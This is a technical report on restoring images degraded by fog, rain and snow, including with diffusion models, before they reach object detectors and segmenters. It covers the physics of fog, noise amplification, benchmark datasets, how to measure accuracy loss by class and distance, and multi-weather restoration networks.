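# Image restoration with diffusion models for computer vision in rain, fog and snow

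## How weather changes an image, and what restoration before recognition does

Computer vision systems name what a camera image shows (classification), draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians in it (object detection), or assign every pixel to a class such as road or sky (segmentation). In this report, a recognizer is a neural network that does one of these tasks. Most recognizers learn from photographs taken in clear weather, and they lose accuracy in rain, fog and snow. Engineers can change the recognizer, usually by training it on bad-weather images as well. Or they can leave it unchanged and first repair the image with a restorer, a model that estimates how the scene would look in clear weather. Restorers for fog and rain are older than deep learning. Since 2022 researchers have also built them from diffusion models, the generative models behind many image generators.

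A camera behind a windscreen films a street in daytime fog, with dark cars 10, 50 and 100 metres ahead. It passes each frame to the restorer, which outputs a picture of the same size with less fog, and the unchanged recognizer draws its boxes on that picture. This two-stage pipeline is practical because nobody has to label new images for the recognizer and one restorer can serve several recognizers. Its weakness is that the recognizer receives only the restored picture, in which the restorer may have smeared or deleted real details or added false ones.

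Bad weather causes several problems for a recognizer, usually together. Fog fades colours and lowers contrast, so the outline of a distant car becomes a faint step between two greys. Raindrops and snowflakes cover parts of objects. Rain streaks also add thin bright lines that belong to no object, and sensor noise, which matters more when contrast is low, can produce edges on smooth surfaces. Weather also makes images differ from those used in training. A recognizer can miss a foggy car that still has enough contrast for a person to see, because nothing in its training images had those pale, compressed pixel values. The loss in performance can be large. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) reports losses of about 15% for detection and 60% for segmentation in simulated rain and fog, with the networks of that time.

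Restoration can in principle undo the shift completely. Missing information is a harder problem. Fog is a useful example because a short formula describes its effect on an image.

### Fog, and the limit on removing it

The standard optical model for daytime fog treats every pixel as a mixture of light from the scene and light from the fog. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to add synthetic fog to clear street photographs, and most work on fog removal starts from it:

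I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

- I is the pixel value that the camera records.
- J is the value it would record in clear air.
- A is the atmospheric light, or airlight: the brightness and colour of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera.
- t is the transmission, the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera, between 0 and 1.
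- d is the distance from the camera to the object, in metres.
- β is the attenuation coefficient, per metre. Thicker fog has a larger β.

The model assumes one value of A for the whole image. This generally holds only by day, because street lamps and headlights light the scene unevenly at night. The model also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere. Sakaridis and colleagues call that assumption strong, but they consider the resulting images good proxies for real fog as long as the transmission map is accurate.

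Meteorologists describe fog by visibility, which in this model is the distance at which t drops to 0.05, or 2.996/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, so its β is at least about 0.003 per metre. A β of 0.02 gives a visibility of roughly 150 m, which *SynFog* (2024), a synthetic fog dataset, labels dense fog under a Chinese national standard. The thickest fog in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) has a β of 0.06 and a visibility of about 50 m.

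In this example, the fog in the street scene has β = 0.02. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the cars have a value of 0.2, the road behind them 0.5 and the fog 0.8. In clear air, the contrast between car and road is 0.30, or about 76 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. At 100 m in the fog, the car has a value of 0.72 and the road 0.76.

| Distance | Transmission t | Contrast between car and road | Grey levels | Noise multiplier 1/t |
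|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.25 | 63 | 1.2 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.11 | 28 | 2.7 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.04 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.015 | 4 | 20 |

The last column concerns the attempt to undo the fog. Anyone who knows A and t can solve the formula for the clear scene:

J = (I − A · (1 − t)) / t

With a perfect camera, this would recover the street exactly. A real camera adds random noise n to every pixel, so the recorded value is I + n. The inversion divides the noise by t as well, giving J + n/t. *Dense Scattering Layer Removal* (Yan, Xu and Jia, 2013) derived this and pointed out that noise nobody notices in the fog can become conspicuous once the fog is removed. Where transmission is below 0.1, which at β = 0.02 means beyond about 115 m, the noise grows more than tenfold. *PhysDNet* (2026), which presents a small fog-removal network for vehicles, checked the rule on 300 frames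 with artificial sensor noise. The squared error of the inversion followed the predicted σ²/t², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, over two orders of magnitude. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether real fog obeys the formula.

The division raises contrast and noise by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. In clear air the contrast is 0.30, a ratio of 30. In fog at 100 m, the camera records a contrast of only 0.04, so the ratio is already down to about 4 before inversion. Inversion brings the contrast back to 0.30 but raises the noise to 0.074, which leaves the ratio at about 4.

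At a given ratio of contrast to noise (SNR), larger details are easier to recover, because averaging over neighbouring pixels suppresses noise but also removes anything smaller than the averaging window. In *Resolution loss without imaging blur*, Treibitz and Schechner (2012) derived a formula for the chance of recovering an edge after the best possible averaging. For a detail m pixels wide, the success rate is erf(SNR / (2 sin(π/2m))), where erf is the error function. A faint detail on the distant car, such as the edge of a door, might have a clear-air contrast of 0.05. Its SNR at 100 m would then be 0.68, which gives a success rate of about 88% if the detail is five pixels wide and 37% if it is one pixel wide. In clear air, the rate would be above 99% even for the one-pixel detail.

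Their photographs of a city in mist show details disappearing in the same order. At 2 km the buildings' windows were lost beyond recovery but their outlines remained, and at 3.5 km the outlines were gone too. The fog's brightness makes this worse, because photon noise increases with the light that hits the sensor. Software can subtract that brightness but not the noise it adds. Treibitz and Schechner concede that their bound covers only linear filters and is probably too pessimistic for better filters. Even with those, small, faint details are lost first.

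Practical methods have to balance noise against leftover fog. Earlier methods set a minimum value for the transmission t, which can leave some haze in dense areas, as Yan and colleagues note. In their example images, a separate denoiser didn't solve the problem either. It left much of the noise when run before fog removal, and destroyed detail along with the noise when run afterwards. Their own method uses information from nearby pixels at a similar depth.

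A restorer and a recognizer work from the same camera pixels, so the restorer cannot add any new observation of the street. It can make the image more like the recognizer's training images. It can also fill gaps with general knowledge from its own training images, for example that the rear of a car usually has two lights. These guesses are often good, but they will be wrong for a car with a broken light. If restoration helps mostly by making images more like the recognizer's training images, then a recognizer already trained on fog should gain little from it. Sakaridis and colleagues found roughly this in 2017, when removing the fog first only marginally improved segmentation by networks trained on synthetic fog.

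### Rain, drops on the lens and snow

Fog droplets measure 1 to 10 micrometres, too small for a camera to register individually, so each pixel records the combined effect of a great many. Raindrops measure 1 to 10 millimetres. Garg and Nayar's *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop* uses this difference in size to distinguish steady weather (fog, mist, haze) from dynamic weather (rain, hail, snow), in which individual particles show up in the image and change it from frame to frame.

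A falling raindrop leaves a streak because it moves while the shutter is open. At 5 metres per second, a drop covers 5 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. Garg and Nayar showed that each drop works as a wide-angle lens and gathers light from almost an entire hemisphere. They tested the optics on an acrylic ball, and the predicted image matched the photograph to within 3 grey levels out of 256. Although a drop is transparent, its brightness therefore depends little on the background, and a streak in front of a dark car can look bright. The usual model for training restorers is much cruder. It treats the rainy image I as the clear image J plus a layer O of thin bright lines, or I = J + O. According to a project page from Columbia University, the visibility of rain depends strongly on exposure time and depth of field, so an operator can reduce it somewhat by adjusting the camera before any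 restorer runs.

Rain far from the camera affects an image much as fog does. *Unifying Physically-Informed Weather Priors in A Single Model for Image Restoration* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in front of the camera into zones, based on Garg and Nayar's work. Close to the lens, a drop's visibility depends on the exposure time and not on its distance. Further out, its visibility falls in proportion to 1/distance. Beyond that, the camera can no longer separate the drops, and together they form a veil that follows the fog formula. A restoration method that only removes streaks would leave this veil in place, along with much of the contrast loss on distant cars.

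Unlike falling rain, a drop that sticks to the lens or windscreen doesn't streak, and it covers the same pixels frame after frame because it travels with the camera. It also bends light, so it can shift or warp the outline of a car, which fog leaves in place. Mor (2022), in *Generating Clear Images From Images With Distortions Caused by Adverse Weather*, describes such drops as secondary lenses with varying amounts of blur, which distort the scene as well as hide it. *TransWeather* (2021), a restorer for several kinds of weather, models the effect as I = (1 − M) · B + R, where B is the clean background, M is a mask that marks the drops and R is the light that arrives through them. The formula puts all of the optics into R and doesn't specify how the warped view relates to the real one.

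Snowflakes are more opaque than rain, and they vary in size, shape and path. The common model blends snow and scene as I = O · α + J · (1 − α), where O is the colour of the snow and α its opacity at that pixel. Removing the flake involves dividing by 1 − α, which amplifies noise, as in fog removal. An opacity of 0.8 multiplies the noise by five. Where α reaches 1, the pixel holds no trace of the scene, and the restorer has to make up the content from the surroundings. Heavy snowfall also adds a veil over distant parts of the scene, as heavy rain does.

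Real weather often combines these effects. *WeatherProof* (2024), a work on segmentation in bad weather, sorts them into particle effects (drops and flakes) and scattering effects (fog, and the veils of rain and snow), which can occur alone or together. To simulate a mixture, researchers apply one model after another, but they differ on the order. The review *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) applies low light first, then rain or snow, then haze over everything. Xu and colleagues apply the haze first and add the particles on top. The order matters for a snowflake one metre from the lens, in front of a car at 100 m. If haze comes last, the simulation dims the flake as if it were as far away as the car, with a transmission of 0.14, although there is hardly any fog between the flake and the camera. Xu and colleagues' order avoids this error for near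 particles, though they say their model is still a simplification. A restorer trained on simulated images learns to invert whichever simulation produced them.

### How a diffusion model produces an image

Restoration is an ill-posed problem because many clear scenes could have produced the same degraded image. One way to choose among them is to use a generative model, which has learned what clear images tend to look like. A diffusion model learns this by being trained to remove Gaussian noise, which is random noise whose values follow a bell curve. *Restoring Vision in Adverse Weather Conditions with Patch-Based Denoising Diffusion Models* (Özdenizci and Legenstein, 2022) sets out the mathematics for using diffusion models to restore images degraded by weather.

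Training starts from a clean image x_0 and a fixed schedule of noise levels, numbered from 1 to T, where T is often 1,000. (The index t now counts steps and has nothing to do with transmission.) Each step scales the image down slightly and adds a little noise. Because all the noise is Gaussian, one can jump to any step directly:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is an image of random noise, and ᾱ_t measures how much of the original remains. It is the product of α_1 through α_t, each a little below 1, so it falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases. At ᾱ_t = 0.9 the mixture is 0.95 parts image and 0.32 parts noise, and a person would easily recognize the scene. At ᾱ_t = 0.01 it is 0.1 parts image and 0.995 parts noise.

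A neural network ε_θ predicts the noise ε from x_t and the step number, without yet accounting for weather. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise, averaged over random images, steps and noise samples.

To produce an image, the model runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise x_T and repeats the following step until it reaches x_0:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) + σ_t · z

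The expression in brackets subtracts a small part of the predicted noise. The last term adds random noise z, scaled by σ_t, so that the result matches the noise level of the next step. With T = 1,000, one image requires 1,000 runs of the network.

Deterministic sampling reduces that cost and needs no retraining. From the current x_t and the predicted noise, the sampler first estimates the finished image:

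x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

The resemblance to the fog inversion is real. Here too a small denominator magnifies errors: at ᾱ_t = 0.01, an error in the predicted noise appears about ten times larger in x̂_0. So the sampler doesn't stop at this rough estimate. It mixes the estimate with the same predicted noise at a lower noise level and predicts again:

x_s = √ᾱ_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · ε_θ

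The new level s can be many steps below t. With T = 1,000 and ten sampling steps, the evenly spaced levels would be 901, 801 and so on down to 1. Özdenizci and Legenstein estimate that this can reduce computation by up to a factor of 100. Because no new noise is added during sampling, the starting noise determines the result, and different starting noise can produce a different image.

Fog and snow are not Gaussian noise, and a diffusion model trained only to remove Gaussian noise would produce some clear street, not the one in front of the camera. A diffusion restorer therefore also needs the degraded photograph as a guide, most directly as an extra input at every step. Where the photograph is ambiguous, the starting noise influences what appears in the restored image. This may be harmless for a viewer who wants a pleasant picture, but the restored image needs checking if a recognizer will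 use it to look for a pedestrian at 100 m.

### Unseen weather, and how to score a restorer

Restorers learn from examples, so their results depend on how closely the weather on the road matches the weather in training. The phrase "unseen weather" has three senses, and a claim about one says little about the others:

- **A new type.** The restorer trained on rain and fog and now receives snow.
- **A new combination.** It trained on rain images and on fog images, and now receives both in one frame.
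- **Real weather after simulated weather.** It trained on images with computed fog, with one airlight and one β per image, and now receives an actual foggy morning with drifting banks and headlights.

Fog that is only thicker than in training falls under none of these, though it is a useful stress test. *PhysDNet* trained its network on fog with β below 0.05 and tested it up to 0.10, a visibility of about 30 m. Restoration quality declined smoothly and stayed above that of the competing networks. Tests on real weather tend to mix several changes. When *PhysDNet* tested its network on two sets of real haze photographs, the camera type also changed, there was no depth sensor, and some of the scenes were indoors. A poor score on such a test can't be blamed on the haze alone.

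Four scores are common, and higher is better for all of them. Two compare the restored image with the true clear one. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the mean squared pixel error in decibels and rises by about 3 dB each time the error halves. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. The other two measure the recognizer's accuracy. mAP (mean average precision) summarizes, over all object classes, how many of the real objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. mIoU (mean intersection over union) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by their combined area, then averages over the classes.

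A good image score doesn't guarantee a good recognition score. Treibitz and Schechner generated patterns of fine and coarse stripes and adjusted the noise so that all were equally recoverable by their formula, but their SSIM scores still differed. *PhysDNet* tested a detector, YOLOv8, on 426 near-infrared street frames with synthetic fog of β = 0.06. The fog cut mAP from 14.3% to 8.6%. Restoring the frames with FFA-Net raised it to 10.7%, while DehazeFormer-T lowered it to 7.9%, below the score without restoration, even though its PSNR was only 0.5 to 1.6 dB lower than FFA-Net's, depending on image resolution. The comparison is rough because the PSNR values come from the paper's general restoration test, the mAP values come from fog thicker than any in training, and a detector that reaches only 14.3% in clear weather is poorly suited to these images. Still, someone choosing between the two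 restorers by PSNR would have expected a small difference in quality and couldn't have told from it that one of them made detection worse.

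## Measuring how much accuracy weather costs

The *PhysDNet* test also scored YOLOv8 without restoration, in clear air and in fog, so it could show that one restorer helped the detector and another harmed it. Anyone planning to restore images needs the same two scores for their own recognizer before running a restorer. The gap between the two scores is roughly the most accuracy that restoration can recover, so if the gap is small, there is little reason to restore the images.

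The baseline takes five steps:

1. Fix the recognizer. Its parameters, input size and settings stay the same throughout.
2. Score it on labelled clear images, ideally of the same places as the bad-weather images.
3. Score it on each kind of weather separately, and on each strength where the strength is known.
4. Break every score down by object class and by distance (or by size in pixels, if nobody measured distance), and write down how many objects each figure rests on.
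5. Keep the result for every single image. A later test of a restorer needs these to find harmful restorations, the images on which the recognizer does worse after restoration than before.

Step 2 is the hardest because nobody can photograph a street with and without fog at the same moment. Researchers either add simulated weather to a clear photograph or pair photographs taken in real bad weather with the most similar clear images they can find.

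### Simulated weather on the same image

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known simulated test set for classification, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of computed damage, including snow, fog and frost (ice crystals on the lens), at five strengths each to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard classification dataset. Every damaged image has an undamaged original with the same content and label, so differences in scene or traffic can't explain a fall in accuracy. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which can slightly affect accuracy, so a careful tester compresses the originals in the same way.

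Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize the five strengths in one number, the corruption error:

CE = (E_1 + … + E_5) / (A_1 + … + A_5)

Here E_s is the classifier's error rate at strength s, and A_s is the error rate of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as the yardstick. A second version first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

Relative CE = Σ(E_s − E_clean) / Σ(A_s − A_clean)

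Subtracting the clean error matters because a better classifier can make fewer errors in bad weather without being more resistant to it. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had a fog CE of 66%, which means it made about two thirds as many errors in fog as AlexNet did. On clean images it made only 55% as many, with an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%, so fog reduced its lead. Snow, with a CE of 78%, reduced it further. These scores are old, but it is still easy to mistake general accuracy for resistance to weather.

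ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud texture that doesn't vary with distance. A car at 100 m gets no more of it than a car at 10 m, whereas in the fog formula distant objects are more obscured, so ImageNet-C can't be used to measure how far away a detector works in fog. Foggy Cityscapes can, because Sakaridis and colleagues made it by adding fog to street photographs with the formula. The labels of the clear photographs still apply, and each strength of fog corresponds to a visibility in metres. However, the fog is uniform and all the scenes are in daytime. A good score on Foggy Cityscapes is also weak evidence for a restorer trained on fog from the same formula.

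### Real weather and its confounds

Real photographs avoid these simplifications, but they rarely come with a clear photograph of the same scene. DAWN contains traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) count 1,027 released images and note that DAWN has no official split into training and test images, so "DAWN mAP" scores from two papers may come from different photographs. RTTS is a set of real hazy photographs with labelled objects. Taylor and colleagues list an older detector, YOLOv3, at 30.8% mAP on it. Without clear photographs of the same scenes, nobody can tell how much the haze lowered that score.

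One way round this is to borrow the clear score from another data set. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, which has some of the most recent figures for detectors. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos. They then tested them on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on real fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a Swiss data set. A box counted as correct if it had the right class and an intersection over union with the true box above 0.5. The best detector in clear weather, YOLO11m, scored as follows:

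| Test images | mAP (%) | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (BDD100K) | 68.2 | | |
| Fog (ACDC) | 68.8 | −0.6 | −0.9% |
| Rain (ACDC) | 51.7 | 16.4 | 24.1% |
| Snow (ACDC) | 51.6 | 16.6 | 24.4% |
| Night (ACDC) | 31.7 | 36.5 | 53.6% |

The detector scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues report this as a loss of 0.00% because their formula sets every gain to zero. The higher score is more likely to mean that the foggy images were easier in other ways than that fog helped. The clear test images contain about 11 labelled cars each and the foggy ones about 4, so the foggy images have less traffic in which cars can hide one another. The kinds of road also seem to differ, since the 490 foggy images contain 401 trucks and the 487 night images contain 22. The country and camera changed with the weather too. Any of these differences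 could raise or lower a score by several points, and the study design can't separate their effects.

Small counts add to the problem, since the foggy images contain only 23 buses. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, found 17 of them (74%), compared with 58% of the buses in clear weather. The 95% confidence interval for the foggy result runs from about 54% to 87%, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The interval would be wider if several of the images show the same bus. The rain figures also need checking, because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rainy images, but ACDC has only about 1,000 for each condition.

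*ACDC* (2021) describes a dataset of 4,006 images of fog, rain, snow and night, each paired by GPS position with an image of the same place in normal conditions. The adverse-condition images are labelled, as are 1,503 of the normal ones. A tester can therefore compare one recognizer's accuracy on both images of a labelled pair, where the city, camera and street layout are largely the same. Traffic differs because the images were taken at different times, so the comparison is most reliable for roads and buildings. For cars and pedestrians, it holds only on average over many pairs.

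Annotators also used the clear-weather images of the same scenes to label parts of the bad-weather images that a person could no longer make out, and they marked those parts in a separate mask. With the mask, one can measure the accuracy loss separately in visible and invisible regions. This is useful before restoration because an error in a visible region may come from unfamiliar pixel values, which a restorer can correct, while in an invisible region it would have to guess the content.

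| Test set | Weather | Main tasks | Clear image of the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Simulated fog, snow, frost | Classification | Yes, identical |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Simulated fog | Segmentation, detection | Yes, identical |
| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow; night | Segmentation, detection | Yes, from another time |
| RTTS | Real haze | Detection | No |
| DAWN | Real fog, rain, snow, sand | Detection | No |

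A sensible baseline uses at least one simulated dataset, for a controlled comparison, and one real dataset, to check that the accuracy loss measured on simulated data is of the right order of magnitude.

### What an average loss can hide

Absolute loss is the clear-weather score minus the bad-weather score, and relative loss is that difference divided by the clear-weather score. The two can rank detectors in opposite orders. In Mahin and colleagues' rain test, the detector DETR fell from 28.0% to 18.1%. Its absolute loss of 9.9 points was the smallest of the five detectors because its clear-weather score was already low, but its relative loss of 35% was the largest. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score across the four conditions, about 80%, but YOLO11m had a higher mAP in every one of them. The score in rain is therefore the better basis for choosing a detector for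 rain. The losses are useful for judging how much accuracy a restorer could recover.

Each of these figures is itself an average over four classes. For YOLO11m in rain, the classes differ widely:

| Class | Clear (%) | Rain (%) | Absolute loss (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 | 5.8% |
| Truck | 63.4 | 49.9 | 13.5 | 21.3% |
| Person | 63.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 23.6% |
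| Bus | 62.3 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| Mean | 68.2 | 51.7 | 16.4 | 24.1% |

The mean loss of 24% is close to the loss for trucks and pedestrians, but it is four times the loss for cars and less than half the loss for buses. mAP gives each class equal weight, although cars make up nearly three quarters of the labelled objects in the rainy images and buses only 2%. An average weighted by the number of objects would show a loss of only about 10% and would barely reflect the failure on buses. Some of that failure may come from Swiss buses looking different from American ones, which image restoration can't fix. In fog, the score for pedestrians fell from 63.9% to 57.3%, but the mean looks harmless because buses and trucks pulled it up.

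An overall score can also hide losses at long range. Suppose a test set has 100 cars, 60 of them near, 30 at medium range and 10 far away. In clear weather a detector finds 58, 27 and 7 of them, or 92 in all. In fog it finds 57, 24 and 1, or 82. It finds only 11% fewer cars overall, but it misses six of the seven distant cars it found in clear weather. The fog formula makes this pattern likely, and it matters because a fast-moving vehicle needs to detect distant cars early.

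The segmentation results in *ACDC* support the same conclusion, although they date from 2021 and their pattern is now more relevant than the scores themselves. The researchers trained a separate copy of one network, DeepLabv3+, for each condition. Mean IoU was similar in fog (68.7%) and snow (70.5%), but fog gave much lower scores for pedestrians (53.5%, against 78.2% in snow) and bicycles (40.1%, against 69.4%). The researchers explain that fog reduces the contrast of distant people and bicycles, which already cover few pixels. Snow caused the most trouble for roads and pavements, which look alike under a white cover.

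*ACDC* also gives evidence of how much of the lost accuracy can be recovered. HRNet, another segmentation network, scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes, the set of clear street scenes on which it was trained, but only 35.3% on ACDC. After training on ACDC, it scored 75.0% on the same kind of images. Most of the 45-point gap therefore came from unfamiliar images rather than from information destroyed by weather or darkness. The 40 recovered points can't be used to predict a restorer's gains, because a restorer can only address the weather, and ACDC's cameras and streets were also unfamiliar to HRNet. Still, training a recognizer on bad-weather images is a strong alternative to restoration. It also didn't reduce accuracy in clear weather when HRNet was trained on both sets together, with scores of 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC.

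### Missed objects at a fixed threshold

mAP has another blind spot. A detector attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every box, and a working system discards boxes below some threshold. mAP combines the results of all possible thresholds, so it doesn't say how many objects the system will miss at the one it uses. Bad weather tends to lower the confidence of correct boxes, and then a threshold that someone chose in clear weather throws out too many of them.

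Taylor and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to bad weather with an unmodified YOLOv8x, aiming to miss at most 20% of the objects in an average image. On DAWN, with a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather reduced the misses to about 19% in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The results were much worse at night. On BDD100K, with a threshold chosen from clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects after dark, and meeting the 20% limit meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

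A baseline should therefore record misses and false alarms at the threshold the system will use, along with mAP. It should also include the result with a threshold tuned to each kind of weather. Retuning a threshold takes almost no computing time compared with running a restorer on every frame, so a restorer isn't worth running if it only recovers detections that a lower threshold would have recovered.

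Calibration scores compare a detector's confidence with how often its boxes are correct. They cover only the boxes the detector produces, so they can't replace a count of missed objects. In Mahin and colleagues' tests, YOLO11m's calibration error was slightly lower in rain than in clear weather (0.016 against 0.021), even though its score for buses halved.

### Vision-language models in bad weather

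Vision-language models are large pretrained models that take images and text as input and answer in text. Researchers have begun to use them for driving, where they may describe a scene, assess a risk or output a path for the car. It is harder to measure how much weather reduces the accuracy of such a model than that of a detector, because the model may answer correctly without relying much on the image.

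*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 existing models on real weather, using frames from K-Radar, a driving data set with simultaneous camera, laser (LiDAR) and radar recordings. Two of the tested models, InternVL3-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B, drafted more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions on about 1,300 frames. A third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refined the questions, and people with doctoral-level training checked them. The results suggest that the models can choose cautious actions without understanding the scene well. GPT-5 chose the right fallback action, such as slowing down, in 92% of cases, but correctly judged whether a proposed path was safe in only 54% and averaged 42% on questions about what each sensor could see. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with 99.8%, 72% and 55%, though its part in refining the questions and labels may have favoured it.

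The effect of weather itself is less clear than Yan, Wang and colleagues suggest. They report a clear gap between normal and bad weather on questions about how visible a given object is to a given sensor. But GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather, 48.2% in snow and 53.6% in sleet, and Gemini's best result came in fog. Of the 11 existing models in this comparison, seven did better in at least one kind of bad weather than in normal weather. One of the other four, Perception-R1, has the same five weather scores as another model, Alpamayo. Those scores are between 7% and 14%, but Perception-R1's overall score on these questions is 46%, so its row is almost certainly a copying error. The frames differ between weather types, as in the detector comparison, and the mix of correct answers may differ too. A model that tends to answer "partly visible" will score higher in weather where that answer is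 correct more often.

Weather had smaller effects in a comparison that used identical scenes. Yan, Wang and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, on DriveBench, a set of driving questions with simulated image damage. Its accuracy on perception questions was 42.8% on clean images, 41.5% in fog, 40.1% in rain and 41.9% in snow. It answered questions about what would happen next slightly better in rain and snow than on clean images. Because its scores were low even on clean images, the small losses are poor evidence of robustness.

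Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, looked at the path a model plans. They added simulated weather to 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a widely used driving data set, at three strengths. Then they measured the average distance between the predicted and the recorded path over the next three seconds, and how often the predicted path would have led to a collision. No car actually drove. One of the systems was DriveVLM, which Liao and colleagues rebuilt from its published description because the original code wasn't available:

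| Images | Path error, easy / medium / hard (m) | Collision rate, easy / medium / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Fog | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.42 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Rain | 0.79 / 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.48 |
| Snow | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.49 |

The collision rate rises by more than half, from 0.29% in clean images to 0.45% in hard fog. That is about nine more frames out of 5,689, and the frames come from only 250 driving scenes, so one or two difficult scenes could account for much of the rise. Most of the rise already appears in the easiest fog.

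As Liao and colleagues increased the density setting of their rain generator from 0.01 to 0.20, DriveVLM's predicted path came slightly closer to the recorded one. This doesn't show that heavy rain helps. DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, from which it can predict a good deal without using images of the road, and the differences may be partly noise. But "easy", "medium" and "hard" are settings of the rain generator, and these results give no reason to think that equal increases in the setting make the task equally harder, or harder at all.

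Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same hard fog images, path error rose about 74% for the camera-only version of Liao and colleagues' own system, from 0.43 m to 0.75 m, but only 19% for DriveVLM. A label like "severity 3 fog" is therefore of little use unless the recognizer's own losses are reported with it. Visibility in metres is a better label for fog because readers can compare it with a weather report. The generators have no such unit for rain and snow, so the safest check is to plot the recognizer's score against the setting. If the score doesn't fall as the setting rises, an average over the settings won't correspond to any particular weather.

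## Training one network to remove several kinds of weather

If the baseline shows a loss worth recovering, the next step is to choose a restorer. The simplest kind is the single-pass restorer, a neural network that runs once per image. Its weather-removal encoder turns the degraded image into features, which are grids of numbers describing edges, textures and larger structures. Its decoder then rebuilds the clear scene from those features.

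The network learns from pairs of images of the same scene, one clear and one degraded by real or simulated weather. The network restores the degraded image, a loss function measures how far the result is from the clear one, and an optimizer adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that loss. *TransWeather* adds two losses. One compares pixels, using half the squared difference unless the difference is very large. The other compares the features that VGG16, a classification network, computes from the restored and clear images, so it penalizes output with the right colours but the wrong texture.

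Pixel losses flatten texture as a side effect. Suppose a rain streak hides a pixel on the distant car, and the true value is equally likely to be 0.2 (paint) or 0.6 (a reflection). Predicting either value gives an average squared error of 0.08, while predicting 0.4 gives 0.04. A network that minimizes squared error therefore learns to predict 0.4, which is wrong in both cases, and doing this across a whole region smooths out the differences between pixels.

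### One restorer per weather type, or one for all

Using separate restorers for rain, fog and snow requires a weather classifier to choose among them for every frame, and a wrong choice sends the frame to a network that never trained on its weather. *Language-driven All-in-one Adverse Weather Removal* (2023) compared this arrangement with a single restorer. When the researchers supplied the true weather type, the best specialist for each type beat most all-in-one models, though their own all-in-one model remained competitive. When a vision-language model identified the weather, the specialists did significantly worse than the researchers' model. Specialists are therefore a reasonable choice only if the classifier is rarely wrong.

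Mixed weather is harder for networks trained on one kind of weather, because none of them is trained to remove all of it. Running two in sequence works badly, at least with older networks. On images with both rain and fog, removing the rain with DetailsNet and then the fog with a second network gave a PSNR of 15.7 dB, and the reverse order gave 13.4 dB. All-in-One, a single network trained on such mixtures, reached 24.7 dB.

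### From several encoders to one

Earlier networks could learn several restoration tasks, but they needed a separate set of trained parameters for each. *All in One Bad Weather Removal using Architectural Search* (Li, Tan and Cheong, 2020) presented a network that handles several kinds of weather with one set. The network, All-in-One, has one encoder for rain with fog, one for snow and one for drops on the lens. The encoders are separate because each kind of weather follows a different formula, but they share a decoder because the clear scene looks the same whichever weather covered it.

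A search algorithm chose the layout of the layers between the encoders and the decoder. It could select ordinary convolutions or four operations that Li and colleagues designed for weather. One of these operations rescales features much as fog removal rescales contrast, and another separates coarse structure from fine. At first, each connection computed a weighted mixture of all the options. Training then adjusted these weights on one half of the data and the restorer's parameters on the other.

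All-in-One also trains against a discriminator, a second network that classifies whether a restored image looks real and which weather it came from. The error in classifying the weather updates only that weather's encoder, so an error on a snow image doesn't change the rain encoder. In Li and colleagues' tests on rain with fog, PSNR fell from 24.7 to 20.8 dB without the search and to 21.6 dB without the weather-classifying discriminator.

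The drawback is that every additional kind of weather needs another encoder. *TransWeather* replaced the three encoders with one, which cut the network from 44 to 31 million parameters. TransWeather is a transformer, a network that uses an operation called attention to combine information from different patches of the image. Several raindrops or snowflakes can fit inside one patch, so it also applies attention to smaller patches, half the width and height.

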